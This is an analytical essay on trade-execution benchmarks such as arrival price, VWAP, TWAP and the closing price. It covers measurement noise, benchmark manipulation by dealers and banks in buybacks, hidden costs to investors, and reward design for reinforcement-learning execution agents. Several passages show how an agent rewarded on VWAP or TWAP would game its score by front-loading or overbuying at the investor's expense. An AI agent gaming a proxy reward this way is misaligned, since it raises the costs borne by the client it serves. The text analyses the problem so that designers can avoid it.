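Most of the shortfall on any one order comes from price movements that would have happened anyway. In *Measures of Implicit Trading Costs and Buy-Sell Asymmetry* (2004), Hu measured the cost of institutional trades from the previous close. The stock's movement from that close to the VWAP of the trading period explained 90.4% of the variation in cost, while the difference between the institution's price and the VWAP explained only 5.7%. Hu concludes that the previous close is a poor benchmark for execution quality. His figures somewhat overstate the case against the arrival price, because that benchmark leaves out the overnight movement. The stock's movement also includes the institution's own impact. Even so, anyone who knew the market's prices could have estimated most of these costs closely without knowing the institution's own prices.

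The size of the noise follows from a short calculation. The last share in an all-day order carries the whole day's random price movement, while the first share carries none. For an order spread evenly over the period, the variance of slippage is one third of the variance of the price over that period, a result that Eisler and Muhle-Karbe (2024), in *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation through Intraday Modeling of Execution Cost*, use as their starting point. With a daily volatility of 2%, the standard deviation is:

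200 bp / √3 ≈ 115 bp

The standard error of an average over n independent orders is 115/√n bp, so getting two standard errors down to 1 bp takes about 53,000 orders. Comparing two agents that trade separate orders takes about 107,000 orders each for the same precision. The real requirement is higher because orders on the same day are not fully independent, since market-wide moves can affect them all.

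Costs are less noisy for shorter orders. *Measuring and Modeling Execution Cost and Risk* (Engle, Ferstenberg and Russell, 2006) covers 233,913 orders that Morgan Stanley's algorithms completed in 2004, none of which lasted more than a day. The average cost relative to the arrival price was 10.09 bp, with a standard deviation of 47.24 bp. With that much noise, about 8,900 orders would give the same precision. The standard deviation was 23.19 bp for the most urgent orders and 59.01 bp for orders that followed the day's volume. The data exclude orders that clients cancelled midway, which made the strategies easier to compare but leaves out the costs of unfinished orders.

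Noise with a mean of zero does not favour any particular way of trading in the long run, but it can mislead designers who choose among many agents on limited data. If they test 20 equally good agents on 1,000 all-day orders each, the standard error of each average is 3.7 bp, and the luckiest agent will typically look almost 7 bp cheaper than the average one. That is more than twice the advantage of de Witt and Pakkanen's best agent over a conventional volume-following schedule. Unlike a broker with live orders, researchers using a simulator can generate as many orders as they like and run competing agents on the same random price movements, so that most of the noise cancels.

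If prices trend over the sample, more data will not remove the bias in implementation shortfall. Hu found that purchases look more expensive than sales in rising markets, and cheaper in falling ones, when cost is measured from a price before the trade. An agent trained on purchases from a long rising market would learn to buy early, and until the market turned it would score well regardless of its skill at finding sellers.

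### Measures with less noise

One remedy is to subtract the part of a stock's movement that it shares with the rest of the market. Bishop's *Distilled Impact*, a research report from the broker Proof Trading, estimates this part from exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that track the whole market or a single sector. A regression gives each stock its own weight on each fund. If the stock rose by 50 bp while the agent was buying, and the weighted fund returns add up to 40 bp, the adjusted movement is 10 bp.

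Bishop fitted the weights on 2018 data and tested them on 2019. The regression reduced the variance of price movements by 38%, compared with 25% when she subtracted only the movement of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The test included ETFs, which made the result look better. When she instead compared the average price in a period with the first price, which is closer to how slippage works, the regression no longer beat the index adjustment. After she retrained it on ten-minute intervals from alternate days, it beat the index adjustment under both definitions. This version reduced the average absolute daily movement from 95 to 79 bp. If slippage shrank in the same proportion, the 53,000 orders would fall to about 37,000.

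The method assumes that a stock's relation to the funds is linear and stable, and that other traders' impact averages out to zero. It also assumes that the agent's order is too small to move the funds, which is usually safe except when the company makes up a large part of its sector. If a stock is 20% of a sector fund, an impact of 10 bp on the stock raises the value of the fund's holdings by 2 bp. With a weight of one on that fund, the adjustment would remove a fifth of the impact it should measure. Madhavan's guarantee no longer strictly applies, because the adjusted benchmark includes prices from after the order's arrival. Bishop acknowledges this trade-off and places her measure between arrival price, which is noisy, and VWAP, which the trader's own purchases affect.

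Eisler and Muhle-Karbe use prices recorded during the order itself. They consider a client who wants to compare brokers, and separate the cost of an order into its impact and a cost per share that mostly reflects the bid–ask spread. In their simulation of stock-index futures, the spread costs 1 bp per order, against noise of about 58 bp. After 1,000 orders, the usual method estimates the spread cost with a t-statistic of 0.54. (The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers generally want at least 2.)

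To estimate impact, they give more weight to price changes at moments when the broker's trading should be moving the price most, such as the start of the order. This raises the t-statistic for impact from 0.95 to 7.32. Their model assumes that impact is proportional to size and decays exponentially at a known rate, whereas the evidence from stocks points to a square-root law and slower decay. A more serious problem for training is that most of the gain comes from random variations in the broker's speed. Their formulas give a t-statistic of only about 2.1 for a perfectly even schedule. The variations work like small experiments because the broker speeds up for no reason connected with the price. An agent that speeds up because the order book suggests a rise spoils the experiment, since the price would have risen anyway.

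To measure the spread cost, Eisler and Muhle-Karbe replace the arrival price with the average midpoint over the life of the order. This lowers the standard deviation by a factor of about 6.5 and raises the t-statistic from 0.54 to 3.57. The market's random movements affect both the agent's prices and the average midpoint, so they largely cancel, as does the agent's own impact. That suits a client who measures impact separately, but an agent rewarded on this comparison alone would have almost no reason to limit its impact.

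## VWAP and other benchmarks that the trader's own trades can move

The volume-weighted average price moves with the market while the agent trades, so slippage from VWAP, like slippage from the average midpoint, is much less noisy than slippage from the arrival price. The formula is:

VWAP = Σ p_i·v_i / Σ v_i

The sums run over all trades in the stock during the period, p_i is the price of trade i, and v_i is its number of shares. Madhavan traces the justification for VWAP to a 1988 article by Berkowitz, Logue and Noser, who proposed it as an unbiased estimate of what a trader with no particular strategy would have paid. VWAP is also easy to compute, which helped in markets where detailed records were expensive. Barzykin and Lillo (2019), in *Optimal VWAP execution under transient price impact*, write that academics mostly study implementation shortfall, while VWAP and a few other benchmarks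 are probably more common in the industry.

Because VWAP includes the trader's own purchases, it also has what Bishop calls a blind spot, where poor trading can go undetected. If the investor's cost on this order is again taken as the true objective, simple arithmetic gives the blind spot's size.

### How much of the cost disappears

Let φ be the agent's participation rate, A the average price it paid, and B the average price of all the trades it took no part in. VWAP is the weighted average of the two:

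VWAP = φA + (1 − φ)B

Subtracting this from A gives the agent's slippage:

A − VWAP = (1 − φ)(A − B)

As φ approaches one, slippage approaches zero. An agent that did all the buying in a stock would match VWAP exactly, whatever price it paid.

Suppose the arrival price is $50.00 and the agent buys 100,000 shares at an average of $50.50. Its purchases make up 60% of the volume, and the remaining trades average $50.40. VWAP is then $50.46, so the agent's slippage from VWAP is 4 cents a share (about 8 bp), or $4,000 in total. Its slippage from the arrival price is 50 cents a share (100 bp), or $50,000 in total. If the price would have stayed at $50.00 without the order, slippage from VWAP measures only 8% of what the order cost the investor.

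The factor (1 − φ) explains only a small part of this. It reduces a gap of 10 cents to 4 cents, but the gap was only 10 cents because the agent's buying had also raised the price for everyone else. The factor barely matters for the average order, which Beason and Wahal found to be 4.8% of volume, but the shared price rise matters at any size. An agent that buys a constant share of the volume all day pays the same average price as everyone else, so its slippage is zero however far it pushes the price. Madhavan concludes that for large blocks in illiquid stocks, VWAP essentially reflects the trade itself, and the trader has little incentive to control costs.

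Some analysts exclude the trader's own trades and use B as the benchmark. In the example, this raises measured slippage to 10 cents, or 20 bp, but still omits four fifths of the cost. Madhavan also criticizes B for averaging prices from before and after most of the trader's activity.

Suppose, for example, that the agent buys everything in one burst at an average of $50.25, which raises the price from $50.00 to $50.50 for the rest of the day. If half of the other trades come before the burst and half after, B is $50.25 and slippage is zero. If the agent buys at the open, everyone else pays $50.50 and the agent beats the benchmark by 25 cents. If it buys just before the close, it does 25 cents worse than the benchmark. The investor pays $50.25 in all three cases. An agent trained on this score would learn to buy at the open, and training on ordinary VWAP would have the same effect, with smaller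 differences in score.

### The closing price and the time-weighted average

Index funds often use the closing price as their benchmark because they want to avoid deviating from it. Suppose an agent has bought 80,000 shares at an average of $50.10 and has 20,000 left to buy late in the day, with the price at $50.15. It buys them all in the last minute at an average of $50.25 and pushes the close up to $50.35. Its average for the whole order is $50.13, which is 22 cents below the close, so it appears to have gained 44 bp. If it had bought the last shares gradually at an average of $50.20, and the stock had closed at $50.20, the investor would have saved $1,000, but the apparent gain would have been only 16 bp.

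Traders call this banging the close. Besides affecting the score, it tends to be expensive. Madhavan reports that prices tend to reverse after days with large published order imbalances at the close, so traders who insisted on trading then had paid a premium.

The time-weighted average price (TWAP) averages prices at equal intervals and ignores volume. The agent's own shares therefore get no extra weight, but its trades still affect the average by moving the price. A quiet minute also counts as much as a busy one, even though far fewer shares can move the price in it.

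### When a guaranteed VWAP is the best contract

A serious theoretical case for VWAP comes from the study of contracts. Under a guaranteed VWAP contract, a dealer promises to sell the client shares at whatever the VWAP turns out to be, then buys them in the market. The dealer's profit per share is VWAP minus the average price it paid. An agent trained against VWAP receives the same reward, so a theory of which contracts give dealers good incentives is largely a theory of which benchmarks make good rewards.

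In *Principal Trading Arrangements*, Baldauf, Frei and Mollner (2020) consider a client who can observe prices and volumes but not the dealer's trades, and who knows less than the dealer about when the market will be liquid. The client may offer any payment that depends on prices and volumes. Baldauf and colleagues prove that paying the VWAP minimises the client's expected cost. It is the only contract that does so if the dealer dislikes risk and any combination of prices and volumes could occur.

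The theorem needs three main conditions:

- Impact is purely temporary.
- The dealer can forecast the volume profile exactly.
- The dealer fixes its schedule before trading starts. (It may react to prices if its trades simply add to other people's volume and price changes are unpredictable.)

Under these conditions, the cheapest schedule is to buy in proportion to market volume. A dealer that does this pays exactly the VWAP, whatever happens to the price. It makes no profit and bears no risk, so the client doesn't have to compensate it for bearing risk. The rest of the proof shows that the dealer has no reason to choose another schedule. Moving purchases from one period to another raises the dealer's average price more than it raises the VWAP, because the VWAP also includes everyone else's shares.

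In a hypothetical example, a dealer has to buy 100,000 shares in a day, while other traders exchange 100,000 in the morning and 100,000 in the afternoon. Without the dealer, the price would be $50.00. In the first of two markets, every 10,000 shares the dealer buys in the morning or afternoon raise the price by 1 cent for that half of the day only. In the second, they raise it by the same 1 cent plus another 2 cents that last until the close.

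| Impact | Bought in morning / afternoon | Dealer's average price | VWAP | Dealer's profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary only | 50,000 / 50,000 | $50.0500 | $50.0500 | 0 |
| Temporary only | 60,000 / 40,000 | $50.0520 | $50.0507 | −0.13 cents |
| Partly lasting | 50,000 / 50,000 | $50.2000 | $50.2000 | 0 |
| Partly lasting | 60,000 / 40,000 | $50.2040 | $50.2080 | +0.40 cents |

The even split is the cheapest schedule in both markets, and a dealer who follows the volume still pays exactly the VWAP when impact lasts. But lasting impact lets the dealer gain by deviating. Near the cheapest schedule, a small shift towards the morning hardly changes the dealer's cost. It raises the price that others pay in the morning, and lasting impact keeps the afternoon price from falling by as much. The VWAP therefore rises by more than the dealer's cost, and the client pays the difference.

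The effect is small in this example. More generally, Baldauf and colleagues prove that VWAP plus a small fee stays close to optimal if lasting impact is small and volume is nearly predictable. They suggest stock-index futures as a market where impact is mostly temporary. Individual stocks fit the condition on lasting impact poorly. Bucci and colleagues found that about two thirds of an order's peak impact was still in the price at the close.

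The theorem also relies on the dealer's dislike of risk to rank VWAP above a price fixed in advance. Baldauf and colleagues note that a suitable fixed price works equally well for a dealer who cares only about average profit, and in their two-period model it still works when impact lasts. An agent trained to maximise its average reward is in the same position as that dealer, so it does not benefit from the protection from risk that VWAP provides, although less noisy rewards do help it learn from fewer orders.

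### How far a VWAP maximiser would go

Barzykin and Lillo work out the best way for a seller to beat VWAP when impact fades gradually. A buyer's best strategy is the mirror image: start with a large purchase, continue buying at a steady rate and finish by selling. The first purchase raises the price for everyone else, and the final sale disposes of the surplus while the price is still high. A buyer minimising implementation shortfall in the same market has no reason to sell.

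If half of the impact disappears in about a third of the trading period, their formula has the buyer purchase 37.5% of the order at the start and 75% during the period, then sell 12.5% at the end. It also implies a simple comparison of costs. If the schedule with the lowest shortfall costs the investor 20 bp, it exactly matches VWAP. The schedule that maximises the VWAP score costs 25 bp and beats VWAP by 5 bp. An agent that moved from the first schedule to the second would improve its score by 5 bp and cost the investor 5 bp more. (The calculation assumes steady market volume and leaves the buyer's own shares out of the VWAP.)

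Baldauf, Frei and Mollner (2024) obtain larger effects with permanent impact in *Block Trade Contracting*. Their model has no volumes, so they use TWAP instead of VWAP. In their example of a $100 million order, the cheapest schedule costs 100 bp. A dealer who has guaranteed the TWAP buys about 16% of the order immediately and another 100% evenly over the day, then sells the surplus at the close. The client pays 133 bp. If the contract uses the closing price, the dealer does all its buying at the close and the client pays 200 bp. With the best weighted average, which puts about 20% of the weight on the opening price, 20% on the closing price and the rest evenly in between, the client pays 120 bp.

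Only the dealer's risk aversion keeps the surplus down to 16%. In the formula, halving that risk aversion doubles the surplus. Baldauf and colleagues also solve a version with a fixed number of periods, no temporary impact and a risk-neutral dealer. With ten periods, this dealer buys 180% of the order in the first six and sells 80% in the last four. If an order of the original size moves the price by 100 bp, the dealer beats TWAP by about 41 bp, while the net cost of acquiring the shares rises from 55 bp to 96 bp. Temporary impact would make such heavy trading less attractive. A rule against selling would prevent the overbuying but would not remove the incentive to buy early.

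Contracts can use a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of prices instead of a pure average. In *Optimal Contracts for Delegated Order Execution*, Larsson, Muhle‐Karbe and Weber (2025) find that such contracts give the client almost the lowest possible cost for many reasonable parameter values.

### What people have done with these benchmarks

Regulators and clients have accused human traders of exploiting benchmarks in much the way these models predict. Baldauf and colleagues describe how HSBC agreed to convert $3.5 billion into pounds for the oil company Cairn Energy at "the fix", a reference exchange rate then based on one minute of trading. Cairn alleged that HSBC manipulated the rate by trading heavily during that minute. In 2015 the rate's administrator extended the period to five minutes.

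In 2008 the CFTC sued the trading firm Optiver over similar conduct in crude oil futures. The settlement price there is a VWAP of only the last two minutes before the close, so volume weighting gives little protection when the window is short. Longer windows seem to help. Baldauf and colleagues cite a study of bank-issued notes with payments linked to share prices. It found more signs of manipulation when the notes used the closing price than when they used the full day's VWAP.

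Share buybacks are the closest human parallel to an agent with a VWAP reward. A company can pay a bank a flat commission to buy back its shares, or it can choose a structured buyback, in which the bank's fee depends on how far it beats a benchmark, the simple average of the daily VWAPs over the life of the programme. The bank decides how much to buy each day and, within agreed limits, when the programme ends. *Dispensing with optimal control* (2024) treats the choice of end date as an optimal stopping problem.

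Beating this benchmark takes no skill. *Share Buybacks in UK Listed Equities* (2025), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives the example of a share with daily VWAPs of 100p, 90p, 100p and 110p. The benchmark is their average, 100p. A company that spends £10,000 a day at those prices buys more shares on the cheaper days, so it gets 40,202 shares at an average of 99.5p, 0.5% below the benchmark.

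Control over the end date is worth more. Suppose a bank spends half of the budget over 60 days at 100p, after which the price falls to 90p and stays there. The bank spends the other half at 90p, so the company's average price is 94.7p however long the second half takes. If the bank finishes in 20 more days, the benchmark is 97.5p and the bank beats it by 2.8p a share. If it takes another 60 days, the benchmark falls to 95p and the margin shrinks to 0.3p. Before fees, the company gets the same number of shares either way, but the bank earns far more by finishing early.

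Dividends provide another opportunity, because a share's price normally drops on the ex-dividend date, when new buyers stop qualifying for the next payment. The FCA found marketing material in which banks said they may buy less before that date and more after it. In *Boards' Dilemma* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), buyback consultant Michael Seigne and finance professor Jörg Osterrieder suggest that this happened in BNP Paribas's 2023 buyback, and they link a 50% increase in daily spending to a dividend of €3.90 a share. A bank that waits pays less but gets a share without the dividend, and the benchmark doesn't appear to adjust for the difference.

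The FCA's data show how easy the benchmark is to beat. Its review covered 165 buybacks worth £40 billion, of which 64 were structured. In 19 completed programmes, the bank guaranteed no discount to the benchmark and took a share of any outperformance as a fee. The company paid that fee in all 19. Yet the FCA found no statistically significant difference between the prices achieved in structured buybacks and those in four simulated alternatives, so the banks had beaten the benchmark without detectably lowering the price companies paid for their shares.

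It is less clear whether companies lost money. In *The Great Deception*, Seigne and Osterrieder (2023) describe cases in which companies set out to buy £200 million of shares but got only £184 million because broker fees took the rest. They estimate excess fees worldwide at up to $8 billion over five years. But Seigne's firm sells advice on the subject, and a high fee can follow a large fall in the share price, which also lets the company buy shares at lower prices.

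The FCA found that average fees were similar for structured and ordinary buybacks, and that in 30% of structured ones the bank paid the company. It also found that the bank's interest could conflict with the company's when the bank finished early after a large fall in the price or slowed down after a large rise. It judged both situations uncommon and found no unmanaged conflicts. Seigne disputed the conclusions in Global Trading's *Expert says FCA buyback review does not draw the right conclusions*, arguing that banks design the benchmark and control the period over which it is calculated. The FCA's comparison included only 55 completed structured programmes, too few to exclude a modest loss. Companies can also negotiate fee caps, set an earliest end date and question the bank about its daily purchases, which may have limited the harm.

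## Costs that fall outside the score

Even if a broker takes the arrival price from the client's records and makes the agent finish every order, the score measures only what one client paid for one order in one security, up to the last trade. The order's impact can also raise prices for the client's later orders, for the broker's other clients, for people who trade related securities, and for everyone else in the market. The client's later orders matter most for judging a reward, because the agent is supposed to serve that client.

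### The same investor, later in the week

Large purchases often take weeks. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) puts the daily volume in a large US stock at about 0.1% of the company's market value, so a fund that wants 1% of the company needs ten days' volume. Bouchaud's *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) uses about 0.5%, which reduces that to two days' volume. At a participation rate of 10%, the purchase would take 20 to 100 trading days. If the fund sends the broker a new order each morning, each order gets a new arrival price.

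Suppose the fund buys $5 million of a stock on each of five days. Each order costs 13 bp against that day's arrival price and leaves the price 10 bp higher. For simplicity, this increase does not fade during the week and nothing else moves the price.

| Day | Arrival price above Monday's (bp) | Cost in the daily report (bp) | Cost from Monday's arrival price (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 13 | 13 |
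| Tuesday | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Wednesday | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| Thursday | 30 | 13 | 43 |
| Friday | 40 | 13 | 53 |
| Average | 20 | 13 | 33 |

The daily reports add up to $32,500, but the fund has paid $82,500 more than it would have at Monday's arrival price. The same omission can occur within a day. *Executing with impact* (Capital Fund Management, 2022) points out that comparing each trade with the midpoint at that moment ignores how far the fund's earlier trades had moved the midpoint.

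These numbers are realistic. In the earlier square-root law example, an order for 1% of daily volume had a peak impact of 20 bp and slippage of 13 bp. On the decay curve that Bucci and colleagues fitted, about 11 bp of that peak remains at the next day's close and 9 bp after four days. The numbers can also be checked by treating the whole week as a single order, since Bouchaud applies the square-root law to orders that last up to several days. An order for 5% of a day's volume has a peak impact of 45 bp and an average cost of 30 bp, close to the 33 bp in the table.

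The fund's accounts may even show a profit. After Friday's order the price is 50 bp above Monday's arrival price, and the fund paid 33 bp above it on average, so at market prices its shares show a gain of 17 bp, or $42,500. That gain would shrink or disappear if the fund tried to sell. *Trading with Concave Price Impact and Impact Decay* (Hey, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2023) calls such gains illusory and values a trader's closing position at what the price would have been without the trader's own orders. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) draws the lesson for regulators that valuing holdings at market prices is too optimistic when trades move prices.

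A fund that relies on the daily reports will also make trades it should avoid. If its analysts expect the stock to rise by 25 bp, buying looks worthwhile at the reported cost of 13 bp but loses 8 bp at the actual cost of 33 bp.

### Expected future flow shortfall

Harvey and colleagues proposed expected future flow shortfall (EFFS) to measure this missing cost, where "flow" means the investor's own orders. The measure matters most for investors whose orders are correlated, so that a purchase today makes further purchases likely.

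The cost that one order imposes on later ones depends on how much of its impact remains and how much the investor goes on to trade. In its simplest form it is:

expected cost to later orders = Σ r_k × E[V_k]

Here r_k is the part of the order's impact still in the price k days later, and E[V_k] is the dollar amount the investor is expected to buy that day, with sales counted as negative. In the example, Monday's order adds 10 bp to the cost of the next four orders, which total $20 million, so it adds $20,000. Tuesday's order adds $15,000, Wednesday's $10,000, Thursday's $5,000 and Friday's nothing. The total is $50,000, which equals the gap between the daily reports and what the fund paid.

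Monday's slippage was only $6,500, a third of what the order cost the fund later in the week. An agent that cut Monday's slippage by 3 bp but left 1 bp more impact in the price would improve its score by $1,500 and cost the fund an extra $2,000 afterwards.

Both quantities in the formula are hard to estimate. Nobody can observe residual impact directly, and future purchases depend on plans that the broker doesn't know, although the investor's past behaviour gives some guide. Harvey and colleagues say their method is straightforward to implement and report that it is competitive with far more complex methods that need much more data. They recommend it for comparing execution methods and deciding how large an order should be.

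A fund in the middle of a five-day programme is an extreme case, because it is certain to keep buying. Bucci and colleagues measured the correlation between institutions' net buying in a stock on one day and on later days. Their fitted curve gives a correlation of about 0.23 for the next day, 0.08 after five days and 0.05 after ten. Over 50 days these correlations add up to about 1.5. If a single fund behaved like this, each $5 million it bought would be followed on average by a further $7.7 million, and the residual impact would add about $6,600 to the cost of those purchases, about as much as the order's own slippage. The estimate is rough, because the correlations combine many funds and use the square root of volume. Some of the lasting price move also probably reflects information and would have happened without the order.

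Residual impact can also help an investor. A fund that buys on Monday and expects to sell half of the shares on Tuesday benefits from whatever remains of the price rise its buying caused. The formula counts this benefit as a negative cost, so a schedule that is good for a fund that trades back and forth can be bad for one that is building a position.

*Cumulative Market Impact of Consecutive Orders Over One and Two Days* (Besson and Lasnier, 2020) provides the main evidence against a large hidden cost. It covers more than 260,000 trades worth over €250 billion. When two orders followed each other on the same day, the second had much less impact than the first. When they came on consecutive days, their impacts were independent, and the second was as large as the first. Besson and Lasnier conclude that ordinary trades do not affect the impact of the next day's trades.

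If they measured each order's impact from the price when the order began, Tuesday's order could show a normal impact while Monday's impact was still in Tuesday's starting price. The example assumes this, with 13 bp of slippage every day. According to the summary of the journal version, Besson and Lasnier (2022), the average impact lasts only a couple of days, which challenges the example more directly. If each order instead adds 10 bp to the cost of the next day's order, 5 bp to the one after that and nothing to later ones, the average cost for the week falls from 33 to 24 bp, which is still almost twice the 13 bp in the daily reports.

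### Other clients and other securities

*Co-impact* (2018) warns that an asset manager that knows the average impact formula may still misjudge its own cost, because that cost depends strongly on what other investors are trading at the time. According to Bucci and colleagues, the square-root law describes the impact of all the day's institutional orders combined into one net order. If two clients of the same broker each buy 1% of a stock's daily volume at the same time, the combined impact is 28 bp, and each client has slippage of about 19 bp instead of the 13 bp it would have had alone.

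Each client's report includes the extra 5 or 6 bp, but this lowers the score of an agent that didn't cause it. A broker that added up all its agents' scores would count the full amount. But if the second client's order arrives after the first is complete, its arrival price already includes whatever remains of the first order's impact, so neither score includes that cost. If 13 bp remain, the cost is $6,500 on a $5 million order. The effect reverses when one client is buying and the other selling, because their impacts partly cancel.

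Orders also move the prices of securities the client isn't trading. *Cross-Sectional Variation of Intraday Liquidity, Cross-Impact, and their Effect on Portfolio Execution* (2018) shows that the usual practice of modelling each stock's impact separately amounts to assuming that only single-stock investors take the other side of the trades. If some of the investors on the other side trade baskets of stocks, an order in one stock affects the prices of others. *Flow Based Asset Pricing* (2023) has a similar model, in which investors' buying and selling moves prices through risk factors that many securities share. The investor who caused this cost may bear part of it. If a fund buys one bank's shares on Monday and another's on Tuesday, the Monday order can raise the arrival price of the Tuesday order.

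The size of these effects is uncertain. Bouchaud discusses estimates by the economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen that spending $1 on a single stock raises the company's long-run market value by about $1, while spending $1 on the whole market raises its total value by about $5. If the effects simply add up, a dollar spent on one stock raises the combined value of all the others by about $4. Most economists would expect far less, since standard models predict a total effect of about one cent per dollar for a purchase based on no information.

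Barone and Lillo also measured the effect on other traders in the same security, using 2.7 million hidden orders from their cryptocurrency data and the visible orders already running when each one began. When visible orders in the same direction made up 10 percentage points more of the overlapping large-order volume, a hidden order had about 0.9 bp more impact at completion. Roughly 0.6 bp of this remained after they allowed for the visible orders' own price pressure. They suggest that market makers treat visible buying as uninformed and so become more suspicious of the hidden buying that remains. Visible orders in the opposite direction lowered a hidden order's impact by about as much.

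### Information leakage

Information leakage occurs when other traders learn about an order before it is complete. They may notice a regular pattern in the child orders, hear about the order from someone who was asked to take the other side, or work it out from public rules. *Optimal Execution with Dynamic Order Flow Imbalance* (2014) calls a strategy myopic if it ignores how its own trades affect the order flow, and counts the classical schedules fixed in advance as myopic.

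If a leak concerns the order being traded, the score includes most of the damage, because the agent pays the higher prices. But a leak about tomorrow's order can add costs that the score omits. Suppose that by Wednesday evening other traders have noticed the fund's daily buying, and they push the price up by a further 10 bp before Thursday's order arrives. Thursday's and Friday's reports still show 13 bp, while the average cost measured from Monday's arrival price rises from 33 to 37 bp. The reports might even improve, since these traders now hold shares they want to sell to the fund.

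Researchers disagree about how much leakage costs. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) cites a long line of work finding that revealing interest in a trade worsens execution, and that hidden orders or private negotiation reduce the damage. *Optimal Execution in a Multiplayer Model of Transient Price Impact* (2016) models traders who know that a large order is coming and buy ahead of it. These traders raise the order's cost significantly, but they typically don't push the price past the level where it later settles, although an earlier theory had predicted they would.

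Qureshi (2026), in *Trading Before a Committed Rebalance*, finds that the effect can be in either direction. His model applies to institutions whose trades others can forecast, such as leveraged funds. A fund that promises twice the daily return of an index has to add about two cents of exposure per dollar of assets whenever the index rises by 1%, which anyone can calculate. In the model, the institution must complete its trade in an auction. It can buy some of the shares beforehand, and so can other traders, who then sell them in the auction.

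If the number of these traders is fixed, a better public forecast always lowers the institution's cost in the version with a single security. If each trader can choose whether to pay a fixed cost to take part, a better forecast may attract more early buying, which brings extra shares to the auction but also raises the price there. The higher price can outweigh the benefit of the extra shares. The same improvement in the forecast can hurt the institution when there are very many small traders and help it when there are few, because a trader whose own orders move the price needs a larger expected profit to take part.

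Barone and Lillo's data favour the benign case, since visible orders had less impact than hidden ones and attracted more offers, especially when the orders were large. But traders announced these orders to everyone at once, which is unlike a leak to a few fast competitors. The theory behind their explanation also predicts that announcing an order saves more in markets with more informed trading, but they found no such pattern.

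*When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) tested an extreme information leak in a simulator, where a market-making agent trained with reinforcement learning was told whether a large order was present and whether it was buying or selling. The order followed a simple schedule of equal slices and made up about 4.5% of volume. Over 20 test episodes with a buy order, the market maker's Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by its variability) rose from 40 before the order began to 150 while it was running. Yet the order's slippage was only 0.24 bp, against 7.05 bp when it traded without the market maker.

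So the market maker profited from the information without any visible cost to the buyer. The agent did badly with sell orders, and slippage again fell, from 10.36 to 2.31 bp. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the leak, because the baseline had no market-making agent. An additional trader offering to buy and sell would probably have lowered slippage even without knowing about the order. The right baseline would have been a market maker trained the same way but without the information.

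### Transfers and losses

Most of these costs are transfers, like the extra $50,000 that the fund pays to the people who sell it shares from Tuesday to Friday. The fund's savers are worse off, but the costs largely cancel out for a regulator who counts everyone's gains and losses.

Some trading costs are not gains for anyone else. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* notes that trading costs may stop investors from making some trades. If a buyer would gain 25 bp from a trade and the seller 5 bp, but the buyer expects to pay 33 bp in impact, they don't trade and the joint gain of 30 bp is lost. The effort traders put into anticipating each other's orders can also be a loss. No other trader receives the fixed cost in Qureshi's model, which covers things like setting up a trading programme for one event.

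Distorted prices also cause losses when they mislead people deciding where to put their savings. *Markets never forget* describes this happening in exchange-traded funds that hold illiquid assets. Money flowing into such a fund pushes up the prices of its holdings, so the fund appears to perform well, which attracts more money until the flow reverses.

A single order adds very little to this distortion. If each dollar spent adds an estimated one dollar to the company's value, a $5 million purchase in a company worth $100 billion permanently raises the price by 0.5 bp, compared with a peak impact of 20 bp. The distortion becomes serious only when many investors keep buying.

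Lower liquidity would also harm everyone who trades, for example if market makers offered fewer shares because they feared hidden orders. The evidence for this is indirect. Visible orders attracted extra offers, which suggests that agents trained to hide their orders miss out on some liquidity, but not that they drive existing liquidity away.

The three readings of the true objective treat these costs differently:

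| Cost | Who gains | Reading under which it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Higher arrival price because of a leak after the investor's decision | Traders who bought first | The investor's cost on this order |
| Higher prices for the investor's later orders, including those in related securities | Later sellers | The investor's total cost |
| Higher prices for the broker's other clients and other buyers | Their sellers | None, as long as it is only a transfer |
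| Abandoned trades, decisions based on distorted prices, thinner liquidity, money spent on anticipating orders | Mostly nobody | Everyone in the market |

An agent can improve one client's report by making the broker's other clients pay more. This harm does not affect the investor whose order the agent is trading, and it cancels out when a regulator adds up gains and losses across the whole market, but no broker could defend it. A broker that wants to prevent it has to count the costs of all its clients together. This objective is broader than the investor's total cost and narrower than the welfare of the whole market.

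## How execution agents are trained and what their simulators charge them for

An execution benchmark produces a single score when an order ends. An agent that acts every minute may have taken 390 actions by then, and the score doesn't show which ones helped. Designers therefore usually break the benchmark into a reward for each step, computed in a simulated market. How they divide the benchmark and how they simulate the market both affect which costs the agent learns to avoid.

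*Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution* (Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, 2006) reported the first large-scale application of reinforcement learning to trade execution, using a year and a half of order data from the NASDAQ exchange. *Machine Learning for Market Microstructure* (Kearns and Nevmyvaka, 2013) later summarised the task as buying a fixed number of shares in a fixed time while spending as little as possible. The market model was crude in places. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025), the agent re-placed all its remaining shares at every step, and the model ignored their position in the queue of limit orders.

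### From one score to many rewards

For a buyer, the simplest reward for step k is:

reward = n_k × (P_0 − P_k)

Here n_k is the number of shares bought in that step, P_k is their average price and P_0 is the arrival price. If the arrival price is $50.00 and the agent buys 1,000 shares in each of three steps, at $50.02, $50.03 and $50.05, its rewards are −$20, −$30 and −$50. They add up to −$100, the negative of the implementation shortfall.

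Espana and colleagues use this reward and subtract a penalty of 100 ticks for each share still unbought at the end, where a tick is the smallest possible price change. Their agent failed to finish buying in 0.045% of test episodes. Cheridito and Weiss instead make the agent sell any remaining shares with a market order.

Small details can make the sum of the rewards differ from the benchmark. Many learning algorithms discount later rewards. Espana and colleagues multiply rewards by 0.995 per step, so a cost at the last of about 25 steps counts roughly 11% less than it would have at the start. Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator*, add a penalty for the depth of the order book that each purchase uses up. The penalty is meant to discourage market impact and to make the agent finish early, since its reward is usually negative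 while it trades and zero afterwards.

*TT-DAC-PS* departs furthest from the benchmark. Its reward is the proportional fall in U(q), the Almgren–Chriss model's expected cost of selling the remaining q shares plus a charge for risk:

reward = [U(q before) − U(q after)] / U(q before)

The agent's execution price doesn't appear in this formula, so an agent that sells at good prices gets the same reward as one that sells the same quantities at bad prices.

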